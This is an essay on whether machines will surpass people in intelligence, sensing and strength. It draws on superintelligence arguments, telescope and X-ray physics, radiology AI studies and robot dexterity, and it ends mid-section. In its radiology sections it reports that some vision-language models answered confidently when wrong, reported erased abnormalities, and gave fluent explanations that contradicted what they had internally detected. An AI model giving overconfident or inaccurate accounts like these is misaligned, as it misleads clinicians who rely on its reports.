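# Whether machines will surpass people in sensing, strength, speed and intelligence, and what the history of tools shows

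## The claim and what it means to surpass a person

People have long built things that outdo the human body at some task. A telescope gathers more light than an eye, and an aircraft is faster than any animal. In the twentieth century, computers overtook people at arithmetic and later at chess. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters disagree about whether machines will also surpass people in intelligence as a whole, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks. Some take the history of tools as a sign that they will. Others think the same history shows people becoming more capable through what they build, and expect artificial intelligence (AI) to continue that pattern.

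An introductory article by AISafety.info, a website run by an international team of specialists and volunteers, states the first view compactly. People have built skyscrapers much larger than themselves, bulldozers much stronger and airplanes much faster. Similarly, the article argues, machines "can eventually become much more capable at general cognitive problem-solving". It gives several reasons. Human intelligence came from evolution, which cannot plan ahead, and humans are merely the first generally intelligent design that worked. The birth canal limits the size of a human head, but a computer can fill a warehouse. Signals in a digital computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain, and engineers can copy or edit a program in ways that are impossible with a person.

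AISafety.info does not number its premises. Written out, with two that the article leaves unspoken (the second and the fifth), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines already exceed people in size, strength and speed.
2. General problem-solving is an ability of the same sort: a person or a machine can have more or less of it, and the two are comparable.
3. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and under tight biological constraints, so human intelligence is probably well short of the best possible.
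4. Engineers do not work under those constraints.
5. Engineers can find a working design for general problem-solving, and can go on improving it past the human level.
6. Therefore machines can eventually become much better than people at general problem-solving.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "can eventually" gives no date and leaves open whether anyone will choose to build such a machine. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) addresses both points in a more careful version of the argument. He argues that such machines will arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, but only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

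Readers are most likely to accept Premise 2 without examining it. Intelligence, unlike strength, has no unit of measurement that everybody accepts. Chalmers grants that his argument assumes a measure of intelligence that applies to any system, and that a critic may deny that one exists. As a fallback, he compares particular capacities, such as programming skill, and asks separately which other capacities increase with them. He also stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. By that rule, the million-fold faster signals in the AISafety.info list would not by themselves make a machine more intelligent than a person, though they would let it finish sooner. One item in the original list did concern quality of thought, the chance to search a larger space of algorithms and "end up qualitatively smarter". A later wording of the article, *Human-level is not the limit*,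 omits that item.

### Two arguments in one

Premises 1 and 2 make an inductive argument that because machines have passed people in one ability after another, they will probably pass them in the next. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building AI smarter than people, applies the same reasoning to mental work. It says that once people have learned to automate a computational task, computers have generally come to do it far better and faster than any human, and cites board games and protein structure prediction as examples.

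People disagree about how quickly this happens. *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the discussion of the text on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and code, unless "very soon" could mean ten years. A defender of the text conceded the exaggeration but argued that skilled humans are not near the top of the possible range. As evidence, the defender pointed to technology in general, where specialised machines almost always beat what an individual can do directly "when machines that can do comparable work are built".

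That last condition considerably narrows the argument. The record includes only tasks for which somebody found a way to build the machine, and leaves out those where every attempt failed. It is therefore decent evidence that machines seldom stall at the human level once they reach it, but much weaker evidence that they will reach it in every ability.

Bulldozers and chess programs are specialised machines, each good for one kind of task, but the conclusion concerns general-purpose AI, meaning one trained system that handles many kinds of mental task without being rebuilt for each. Adding another specialised machine to the list does not obviously bring the general one closer. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts from over 30 countries helped to prepare, makes the same distinction between general and specialised systems. CADE's *Second International AI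 Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes the report's subject as models that perform a wide range of tasks, as opposed to systems with a single function.

Premises 3 to 5 form a different argument, which does not depend on the history of tools. According to this argument, human abilities are what evolution happened to produce, and there is no reason to think they are a physical limit. The argument combines two claims, that people can build general intelligence and that intelligence can exceed the human level.

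For the first, Chalmers reasons that evolution reached human intelligence without forethought, so people, who can think ahead, should be able to reach it much faster. Birds similarly showed that heavy things could fly before anyone had built an aircraft. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) point out a flaw in this argument. Even if evolving human-level intelligence took such extraordinary luck that it happened on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved easily. We therefore can't tell from the fact that humans evolved whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

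Shulman and Bostrom then asked how much of the argument survives this objection. The answer depends on unsettled questions about how observers should reason from their own existence. Under some assumptions the objection disappears. Under others it still weakens the argument, although the fossil and biological record rules out many of the ways in which intelligence might have been very hard to evolve. They conclude that evolution should raise one's confidence in human-level AI, but by less than enthusiasts suppose. They also estimated that rerunning the evolution of nervous systems on computers within a year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer reached 10^16. A more efficient search might reduce the requirement by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25; they could not tell. But engineers don't have to rerun evolution to build AI. Today's general-purpose AI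 came out of machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as a separate route.

This objection does not affect the second claim, that there is room above the human level. Even if evolution rarely produces a human-like mind, that is no reason to think such a mind is the best possible. A critic would have to hold, as Chalmers puts it, that people are at a limit point of intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path to anything higher. He thinks there is little reason in advance to believe either, and physical comparisons support him. MIRI notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, though they are still far less energy efficient. But room above the human level does not guarantee a route to it, which premise 5 requires.

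Definitions of superintelligence differ on how far a machine must surpass people. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. This resembles the "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. MIRI's definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires a substantial lead in all capacities. Chalmers requires a machine to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A general-purpose AI need not come near any of these standards, since one that handled a hundred kinds of task at the level of a mediocre clerk would still be general-purpose.

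### A crane and a furniture mover

Whether a machine has surpassed people depends on which people it is compared with and on what task. The notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online course on Bostrom's later book about the subject, describe ambiguities in the term "human-level". The term doesn't specify which humans a machine must match, how many of them, or whether it must match them at everything people can be paid to do or only at mental tasks. It is also unclear whether machines would qualify if they took over nearly all jobs because they were cheap, but did the work worse. The notes add that almost everyone used to work in farming, so if the test is displacing most workers, farm machinery perhaps reached human level long ago.

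A tower crane can lift so much more than any person that it makes no difference whether we compare it with a typical furniture mover or the strongest weightlifter alive. In mental work, the range of human ability, from beginners to the best in the world, is often wide enough to matter. A program may write better than most people but worse than good novelists, so whether it has "surpassed humans at writing" depends on which people we mean. For this reason, Chalmers calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" only if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

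A crane can lift more than any person, but it cannot move a household out of a third-floor flat. A mover also wraps the mirrors, finds the angle at which the sofa will clear the banister, and asks the owner which boxes are fragile. The crane can do only the lifting, and only if somebody gets the sofa to a window. General-purpose AI was similarly uneven at the start of 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, AI agents (systems that plan and use software tools on their own) could complete a variety of programming tasks with little oversight, but not the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs.

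Whether a machine surpasses a person also depends on the conditions. The crane's rated load assumes firm ground and moderate wind, and the operator has to stop in a gale. The mover's best lift is much smaller, but he can manage something close to it in the rain, in a building he has never seen. A machine can therefore have the higher peak performance while a person performs more reliably. According to Inside Privacy, the same report found general-purpose models less dependable on projects with many steps and in unfamiliar languages.

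The comparison is also unfair to the mover because the crane has an operator, so it sets a person with a tool against a person without one. If the mover had a trolley, a van and a hired furniture lift, much of the crane's advantage on this job would disappear. Anyone comparing machines with humans therefore has to specify whether they mean unaided humans, working with body and mind alone, or humans with the best instruments and software available. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer the second because, they argue, human ability has always included technology. Chalmers instead fixes the human baseline at present standards and counts minds with technological extensions as artificial, so a person whom tools had made intelligent enough would count as an AI+. Under his definitions, a success for people with their tools can be a case of machines surpassing people.

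### Extension and replacement

The idea that tools enlarge a person is much older than computers. Ernst Kapp, a German schoolteacher, made it into a general theory in *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877), translated as *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology*. He held that people unconsciously project the forms of their own organs into what they make, so that a toolmaker only ever reproduces himself. In his account, the first hammer was a forearm with a clenched fist. When a stone is fixed to a wooden handle, the handle lengthens the arm and the stone replaces the fist. Similarly, the bent finger became a hook and the hollow hand a bowl. Kapp thought the original was still recognisable in the largest steam hammer, and that a steam mill and a hand mill share the same essential part, a millstone that does the work of grinding teeth.

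This fails as a theory of shapes. The philosopher Philip Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, points to fishing nets and airplanes, which don't usefully resemble any organ, and to electric light, which does something no part of the body does even weakly. Brey also notes that Kapp tended to describe tools as replacing organs more than supplementing them. A stone hammer does replace the fist, but only the fist, since a person still swings it and decides what to hit. Brey's own example is the car, which makes the legs redundant for getting about. A telescope, by contrast, works only together with an eye. But the driver and the astronomer both still direct the machine and use what it delivers, so both machines extend the person. A machine replaces the person only when it does the whole job, so that adding a person no longer improves the result.

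In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), written for the US Air Force's research office, the engineer Douglas Engelbart applied the idea of extension to thinking. By augmenting the intellect he meant raising a person's ability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. He argued for improving the whole system of a trained person working with artifacts, language and methods. He imagined an architect designing a building on a steep hillside, using a screen three feet across and a computer called the "clerk". The clerk redraws the view each time the architect tries different walls and floors. It also calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

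Engelbart also used transport as a comparison, but interpreted it in the opposite way to AISafety.info. He saw no reason why people's intellectual effectiveness should not improve as much as their mobility had since the days of horses and sailing boats. In his version, the traveller has become faster. Both descriptions of an aircraft are accurate, so the example can't show which view is right.

Calling a machine a tool does not settle whether it has surpassed people. Brey replaces Kapp's theory with a broader one, in which an artifact extends people by adding to the means they have for carrying out their intentions, and he allows other people to serve as such means. A landlord who cannot calculate how much rice to plant may hire an expert, who then extends the landlord's mind. The landlord requests the calculation and uses the answer, but contributes nothing to working it out. An AI that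 beat every human at every task could also be an extension in this sense, provided it carried out somebody's wishes, and it would still have surpassed them all. Engelbart's architect, unlike the landlord, contributes to the work. He chooses the site plan and judges whether the building suits the hill, and the design would be worse without him.

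## Sensing: telescopes, X-ray machines and machine vision

An instrument can outdo a sense organ by collecting more of a signal, resolving finer detail, or detecting something the organ can't. None of these requires the instrument to interpret the signal. For most of the history of instruments, people did the interpreting, and only in the last decade or so have machines begun to do it well enough to be compared with specialists.

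### Telescopes

A telescope collects more light and resolves finer detail than an eye because its aperture, the width of its main mirror or lens, is larger than the pupil. The amount of light collected increases with the square of the aperture. An adult's pupil opens to about 7 mm in the dark. A 10-metre mirror is about 1,430 times as wide, so it collects about two million times as much light.

Diffraction sets the limit on detail. Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, so the image of a star is a small fuzzy disc with faint rings around it. OpenStax's *4.5 Circular Apertures and Resolution*, part of a free physics textbook, gives the usual criterion: two stars are just distinguishable when the centre of one disc falls on the first dark ring of the other. That happens at an angle of

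θ = 1.22 λ/D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, D is the aperture and θ is in radians. For green light of 550 nanometres and a 10-metre mirror, θ comes to 0.014 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The eye manages roughly 60. Diffraction explains most of the eye's figure in daylight, since a pupil of 3 mm, the size that Mississippi State University's *Chapter 35* assumes for someone looking at a bright screen, gives a limit of about 46. A pupil of 7 mm ought to bring this down to 20, but night vision is actually blurrier. The outer parts of the eye's lens focus badly, and the cells that work in dim light pool their signals over larger patches of the retina.

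In theory, then, the big mirror resolves detail some 4,000 times finer than the eye can, but without correction a telescope on the ground falls far short of that. Even at a good mountain site, turbulence in the air smears a star over half an arcsecond or more. This leaves a 10-metre telescope about as sharp as a large amateur one, though it still collects far more light. Many observatories now correct for the turbulence with a flexible mirror that changes shape hundreds of times a second. The alternative is to put the telescope above the atmosphere. The Hubble Space Telescope's mirror is only 2.4 metres across, but its theoretical limit is about 0.06 arcseconds, which OpenStax calculates would separate two stars half a light-year apart in the Andromeda galaxy, two million light-years away. Space telescopes can also record ultraviolet light and X-rays, most of which the atmosphere absorbs.

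Cameras can also collect light for much longer than the eye. The eye sums light over roughly a tenth of a second, so a faint star looks no brighter after an hour of staring. A camera that keeps its shutter open for the hour collects 36,000 times as much light as it would in a tenth of a second. The faint glow of the sky builds up too, which reduces the benefit. When that glow dominates, the contrast between the star and the random noise grows only with the square root of the exposure time, so an hour improves it by a factor of about 190.

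An instrument can collect more signal than the eye and detect waves the eye cannot see, yet resolve less detail. The radio dish at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, was 305 metres across. Because radio waves are so much longer than light waves, its diffraction limit at a wavelength of 21 cm was about 170 arcseconds, nearly three times coarser than the resolution of a person with good eyesight.

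The diffraction limit also applies to microscopes, and it keeps an ordinary light microscope from separating points closer than about 0.2 micrometres. Chemists and physicists got around this limit by controlling when individual molecules in a sample glow, which let them locate the molecules far more precisely than the formula allows for a normal image. The technique won the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

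### X-rays and gravitational waves

An X-ray machine sends radiation that people cannot see through the body and onto a detector. Each thin layer of material removes the same fraction of whatever reaches it, by absorbing or scattering it, so the beam weakens exponentially:

I = I₀e^(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity that enters, I is the intensity that comes out, x is the thickness, and μ depends on the material and the energy of the X-rays. Bone absorbs more than soft tissue because it is denser and contains calcium and phosphorus, whose heavier atoms absorb X-rays much more strongly than the carbon, hydrogen and oxygen that make up most soft tissue. At an energy typical of medical imaging (60 kiloelectronvolts), μ is about 0.2 per centimetre for soft tissue and 0.6 for bone. Two centimetres of muscle therefore let through about 67% of the beam, and two centimetres of bone about 30%. Less radiation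 reaches the detector behind the bone, and by convention that region appears white.

The same law explains why X-rays show some things badly. A tumour has almost the same μ as the tissue around it. The detector also records only the total attenuation along each line through the body, so a rib can hide whatever lies behind it. A computed tomography (CT) scanner avoids the second problem by taking X-ray measurements from many angles and calculating μ separately for each small block of the body.

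Like a telescope, a plain X-ray machine extends human sight. It produces a picture but doesn't mark anything in it as broken or cancerous, so somebody has to read the picture to make a diagnosis.

Gravitational-wave detectors are a more extreme case, because they measure something so far outside ordinary experience. Each of the two LIGO detectors in the United States splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two perpendicular arms 4 km long, and compares the light that comes back. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm and shortens the other. In the first detection, in September 2015, the difference was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or one four-hundredth of the diameter of a proton. The signal lasted a fraction of a second among much other noise. An unaided person can learn little from the raw output, so physicists rely on software to find such events.

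### Where living senses hold up

The smallest possible amount of light is one photon, and people seem to be able to detect it. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues had three young men sit, one at a time, in a light-proof chamber for more than half an hour while their eyes adapted. Each trial had two brief intervals, marked by sounds, and the subject had to say which one had contained light and how confident he was. A crystal produced photons in pairs, with one going towards the eye and the other to a camera, so the researchers could later identify the 2,420 trials (of 30,767) in which a single photon was heading for the eye.

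The subjects were right 51.6% of the time in those trials, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. When they were most confident, they were right 60% of the time, which is clearly better than chance. Most photons that enter the eye never trigger a response in the retina, so even a perfect observer would have had to guess on most trials. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the selected trials produced a real signal, which would give such an observer a score of about 53%. The sample is small, and the researchers had to pool the three men's answers because no individual's results were significant alone.

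Evolved abilities don't always fall well short of what physics allows. Evolution could not have improved on the smallest amount of light the eye can detect, though it left plenty of room for improvement in other respects. Good electronic detectors register most of the photons that reach them, and the experiment depended on a camera sensitive enough to count single photons.

Fingertips are also sensitive. *Water-Induced Finger Wrinkles Do Not Affect Touch Acuity or Dexterity* reports that 38 people with dry fingers could tell the direction of a grating down to an average threshold of 1.3 mm. In a smaller group, the average person could feel a vibration of 0.8 micrometres, about a hundredth of the width of a hair, at 125 cycles per second. In *Tactile perception of randomly rough surfaces* (Sahli, Prot and colleagues, 2020), people judged the similarity of 3D-printed samples mainly by the finest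 roughness and much less by the layout of the bumps.

Instruments can beat the fingertip on any one of these measurements. Laboratory probes trace surfaces to within nanometres, and artificial fingertips can detect features of a few hundredths of a millimetre by filming a soft gel from behind as it deforms. Engineers have had more trouble matching skin as a whole, which covers the hand, bends with it, senses pressure, stretch, vibration and heat together, survives years of use and repairs itself.

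Smell is probably the sense in which biology compares best with portable equipment. People can detect around one part per billion of the sulphur compounds that gas companies add to natural gas, and trained dogs can detect some substances at parts per trillion. A laboratory mass spectrometer can match this for a compound it is set up to measure. An "electronic nose", an array of sensors whose electrical properties change when vapours stick to them, is usually much less sensitive, and its readings shift with humidity and age. A person has about 400 types of smell receptor and a dog has roughly twice as many, whereas an electronic nose may have a dozen sensors. A dog can also follow a scent through a crowded airport to the suitcase it came from.

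### From pixels to a diagnosis

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. A neural network turns the grid into a label through many multiplications and additions. In one common design, the first layer slides small grids of weights, often three by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds the products. The sum is large where the pixels resemble the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between light and dark. Each subsequent layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and later layers respond to larger structures, such as the outline of a rib. The last layer produces a single score z, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which developers treat as the probability of a finding such as a fracture.

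The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on images that doctors have labelled, measures how wrong each probability was, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the network separates fractures from healthy bones, although nobody has programmed in a description of a fracture. The weakness is that training rewards the use of any feature that separates the training images. If most of the fracture images came from one hospital's scanner, the network can score well by detecting marks left by that scanner instead of fractures, and may then fail on images from other hospitals.

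Producing a written description requires more components. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes Neuro-VL, a system that reads brain scans. A visual encoder turns the scans into lists of numbers, and a connector passes these to a language model. The language model writes a report one piece at a time, choosing each based on the image data and the text so far. It can therefore write a sentence that is fluent because it resembles other radiology reports, even when the image does not support it.

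Researchers usually measure a reader's accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the reader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan from a patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen scan from a patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader gets 1. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears.

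### Specialised systems against radiologists

Some of the best evidence that a machine can read scans better than specialists comes from pancreatic cancer. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection*, Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025) trained a system on CT scans from 2,224 patients, then tested it on scans they had set aside from patients at five hospitals. For 391 of these patients, 144 of whom had the cancer, they also collected readings from 68 radiologists in 12 countries. The AI's AUC was 0.92 and the radiologists' was 0.88. The researchers fixed the analysis in advance and confirmed the diagnoses with tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up.

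The radiologists worked without the clinical history and earlier scans they would normally have, according to OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study*. A better AUC also doesn't make the system ready for screening. Radiology Business' *AI spots more pancreatic cancer than radiologists* gives its sensitivity as 85.7% and its specificity as 83.5%. If a hospital used it at those settings on 10,000 people, ten of whom had the cancer, it would find eight or nine of the ten cases and raise about 1,650 false alarms. John Hermans, a radiologist who worked on the study, also says in ecancer's *Diagnostics for pancreatic cancer improve with the help of AI* that it is too early to use the AI directly for early diagnosis.

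Another system, PANDA, has a much lower false alarm rate. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* reports that it had a specificity of 99.9% on 20,530 consecutive patients, which would mean about ten false alarms in the same imaginary hospital. PANDA reads CT scans taken without the injected dye that normally makes these tumours visible. Its sensitivity on these scans exceeded the average radiologist's by 34.1%, so it may be finding traces that people mostly cannot see. But its developers ran it on past scans, and the review found no evidence that either system has led to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

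For prostate cancer, the results depend heavily on which radiologists the AI is compared with. In a large 2024 study, an AI system outperformed radiologists who read MRI scans for the study. However, The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reports that the researchers could not show that the system was at least as good as the readings made in routine practice, where teams from several specialities discuss the patient. Again, the machine did better in the test where doctors lacked some of their usual information. In another comparison, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, the AI alone also outperformed the unassisted readers.

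A successor to the 2024 system shows how accuracy can vary from place to place. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of it on three outside groups of patients. Its AUC remained high, at 0.84 to 0.89, but the practical results were less consistent. With the system set to avoid false alarms, it found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in one screening group but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the other screening group, it reduced unnecessary biopsies by more than 19% and found about as many cancers. Lead researcher Anindo Saha and colleagues recommend that hospitals check such a system on their own patients and keep checking. They claim only that its accuracy is comparable to that of routine readings.

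Poorer images are one reason for the variation. *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm* (Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues, 2024) found that the algorithm performed only modestly on scans from outside hospitals, and did better when the images were good and the tumours were large. ReachMD's *Evaluating AI in Prostate MRI* (2025) describes a screening group in which an AI matched the radiologists' sensitivity but raised more false alarms, often because of blood vessels near the prostate. All of these studies used scans that doctors had already read. MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) reports the launch of PARADIGM, an international trial led from University College London that will compare AI with expert radiologists on new patients.

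Commercial AI systems are not especially good at finding fractures on CT. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, puts their combined sensitivity at 77% and their specificity at 93%, so they miss nearly a quarter of patients with fractures. Reported sensitivity is higher on ordinary X-rays, at 82–92% in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*. But the review rates that evidence as low in strength, and the radiologist did better in the study that used CT to establish the right answer. Performance also varied greatly with the task in this review, where AI alone caught 95% of critical findings on chest X-rays but only 64% when the target was every abnormality.

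A radiologist is expected to notice every abnormality, including ones nobody asked about. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a broader system, notes that most AI models for radiology handle only one type of image, usually the chest X-ray. Beating radiologists at detecting one cancer on one kind of scan is a real achievement, but a machine that does this is still specialised.

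### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI can attempt any scan, and it has improved quickly from a poor start. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five leading models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that a newer model scored 51% on the same test.

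The second version of the exam, with 200 cases and 16 models, also scores confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, was almost as accurate as the radiologists, so the remaining gap comes largely from models answering when they should have declined. The exam's developers found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases.

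Other tests are designed to expose particular faults, so their failure rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary scans. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real cases, each with a feature known to mislead readers who rely on familiar patterns. The models stopped reading an image at the first abnormality. This is a known mistake among radiologists, who call it "satisfaction of search".

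A model's explanation can be nearly worthless as evidence that it used the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models on chest X-rays, including 432 that showed a collapsed lung. Two of the models answered "no" to every question about a collapsed lung, so they missed all 432 cases. They backed up their answers with fluent explanations that listed the signs of a collapsed lung as absent. Yet a simple statistical test on the models' internal activity could identify which lungs had collapsed. The networks had detected the condition but failed to report it, which shows that detecting and interpreting can be separate even within a single machine.

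These were weak models by late 2026 standards, and some open models do much better. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared one of these better models, Gemma-4-26B, with three human readers on a small set of chest X-ray questions. The model scored 69%, and the people scored 59%, 74% and 81%. But as the paper's title indicates, the model may not have relied much on the image when it answered correctly.

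*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on medical images edited to remove the abnormality, and counted how often they still reported it. A Gemini 4 model, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still reported between 37% and 66% of the erased abnormalities. Cautious instructions, higher image resolution and more time to reason did not bring the rates below that range. MedScope-4B, a much smaller model built for medical images, reported 7%.

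Specialised training seems to explain a good part of such differences. Neuro-VL learned from nearly a million brain-imaging studies, private hospital data that the makers of general-purpose models mostly cannot get. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* found that it diagnosed and located abnormalities better than leading general models and was harder to mislead with a false clinical assumption. MedScope-4B's advantage was narrower. Its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well than the large models' did, so a doctor would have had more trouble telling which answers to check.

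## Strength: engines, motors and hands

Strength involves both producing force and applying it with skill. Engineers solved the first part long before the second, just as they learned to collect signals long before they learned to interpret them.

### Levers, presses and engines

A lever trades distance for force. If friction is negligible, the work that goes in at one end equals the work that comes out at the other:

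F₁d₁ = F₂d₂

If a two-metre bar pivots 10 cm from the load, a push on the long end becomes 19 times stronger at the short end, but the load moves only one-nineteenth as far as the hand. Gears similarly increase torque (turning force) by reducing speed. When a wheel with 20 teeth drives a wheel with 100, the larger wheel turns at one-fifth the speed with five times the torque.

A hydraulic press uses a liquid instead. The pressure p is practically the same throughout the connected liquid, so the force on a piston depends on the piston's area A:

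F = pA

At 20 megapascals, about 200 times atmospheric pressure, a piston with an area of 0.1 m² pushes with 20,000,000 × 0.1 = 2,000,000 newtons, about the weight of 200 tonnes.

A person could produce this pressure by hand. A pump piston of 1 cm² would need a push of 2,000 newtons, and a ten-to-one lever would reduce that to 200, about the force needed to lift a 20 kg suitcase. But the large piston has 1,000 times the area of the small one, so the hand would travel a kilometre in total to raise it by 10 cm. The work is 200,000 joules however the person arranges the levers. Someone who sustains 75 watts, a reasonable rate for manual work over a whole day, would need about 45 minutes.

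A manual worker who averages 75 watts does 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work in an eight-hour day. A 100 kW engine, the size in an ordinary car, has about 1,300 times the worker's power and can do the same work in 22 seconds. The engine burns fuel, and the hot gas expands and drives a piston, so the energy comes from outside the body. Even an elite cyclist, who can keep up about 400 watts for an hour, produces only 1/250 of the engine's power. At 30% efficiency, the engine can do about four and a half days of the worker's labour on one litre of petrol.

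### Muscle against motor

Muscle does better when the comparison covers more than total power. These are typical values:

| | Human muscle | Electric motor | Hydraulic cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (force per area) | about 0.3 MPa | 0.01–0.1 MPa between the fixed and turning parts | 20–35 MPa |
| Peak power per kilogram | 100–300 W | 1–10 kW in most vehicle motors | several kW, without the pump |
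| Efficiency | 20–25%, from food to work | 85–95%, from electricity to work | often below 50%, including pump and valves |
| Endurance | hours, at a small fraction of peak power | continuous at rated power, given supply and cooling | continuous, until seals or fluid wear out |
| Self-repair | heals, and grows with training | none | none |

The gap in power per kilogram between machines and people is still growing. In October 2025 the British company YASA announced a 12.7 kg car motor with a short-term peak of 750 kW, or 59 kW per kilogram, though that weight excludes the battery and electronics. Efficiency figures for electric motors make them look somewhat better than they are, because they exclude the energy lost in generating the electricity, which is around half in a power station that burns fuel.

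Muscle produces more force per unit area than an electric motor. A motor gets its power mainly from turning fast rather than pushing hard, so engineers usually put a gearbox between a robot's motor and its joint. A gearbox with ratio N multiplies the torque by N, but it also multiplies the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by N², or 10,000 times for a ratio of 100. This makes the joint hard to move from outside, and friction in the gears hides small contact forces that a controller could otherwise detect from the motor current. Some designers use larger motors with ratios near 10, which make the joint more responsive but heavier. Muscle needs no gearbox, and a person can stiffen or relax it at will.

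The body also has a lighter energy store, since a kilogram of fat holds about 37 megajoules and a kilogram of lithium battery holds less than one. Even though muscle wastes three-quarters of the energy it gets from fat, the fat delivers roughly ten times as much work as the battery. Petrol does better still, but few people would want a petrol-driven robot indoors. A heart beats around three billion times in 80 years without being serviced, and the body repairs itself, which no motor does.

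### Taking one piece of fabric from a stack

Extra force is no help to a garment worker who has to take the top piece of fabric off a stack. If she presses a finger on it and pulls sideways, the top piece will come away only if the finger grips it better than it grips the piece below. Friction is roughly proportional to the force N that presses two surfaces together, so the condition is

μ₁N > μ₂N

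where μ₁ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cloth, and μ₂ the one between cloth and cloth. N cancels out. Pressing ten times harder improves the finger's grip tenfold, and it also makes the two pieces of cloth cling to each other ten times as strongly.

The worker often pushes the top piece of cloth until it buckles, then pinches the ridge. She knows from experience where a ridge is likely to form, and pushes there. She can feel when the cloth is about to escape, because the edge of the contact area starts to slide before the middle does. The palm side of each hand has around 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres, some of which respond to these slips. She tightens her grip within about a tenth of a second, usually without noticing. She holds the cloth only a little harder than necessary, which avoids stretching it, and squeezes more firmly just before she lifts.

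A robot's fingers tend to block its cameras' view at the moment of contact. *Introducing Helix 02*, from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, describes a partial remedy that puts cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. The company has shown the hands picking out single pills. Objects that change shape are a harder problem. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a crumpled shirt can bend almost anywhere, so a full description of its shape might take thousands. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls explicit models of such objects "brittle and unreliable". The company instead trains a neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements.

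In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, who runs the Chinese sewing-technology company Aitu, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, since too much force deforms it and too little lets it fall. In factory trials, Aitu's robots separate pieces successfully 97% of the time, and more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets the quality standard. Both figures are for one product category and one type of fabric, and Lou says unfamiliar materials remain a key unsolved problem. The robots fail on about 30 of every thousand pieces, so a person has to stay nearby. Aitu still estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months.

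### Moravec's paradox

In 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt ever has, yet no robot could reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University draws this contrast in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) and points out that a running track is predictable. But a shirt may be inside out or have a sleeve trapped under something else, and lifting one corner moves the rest.

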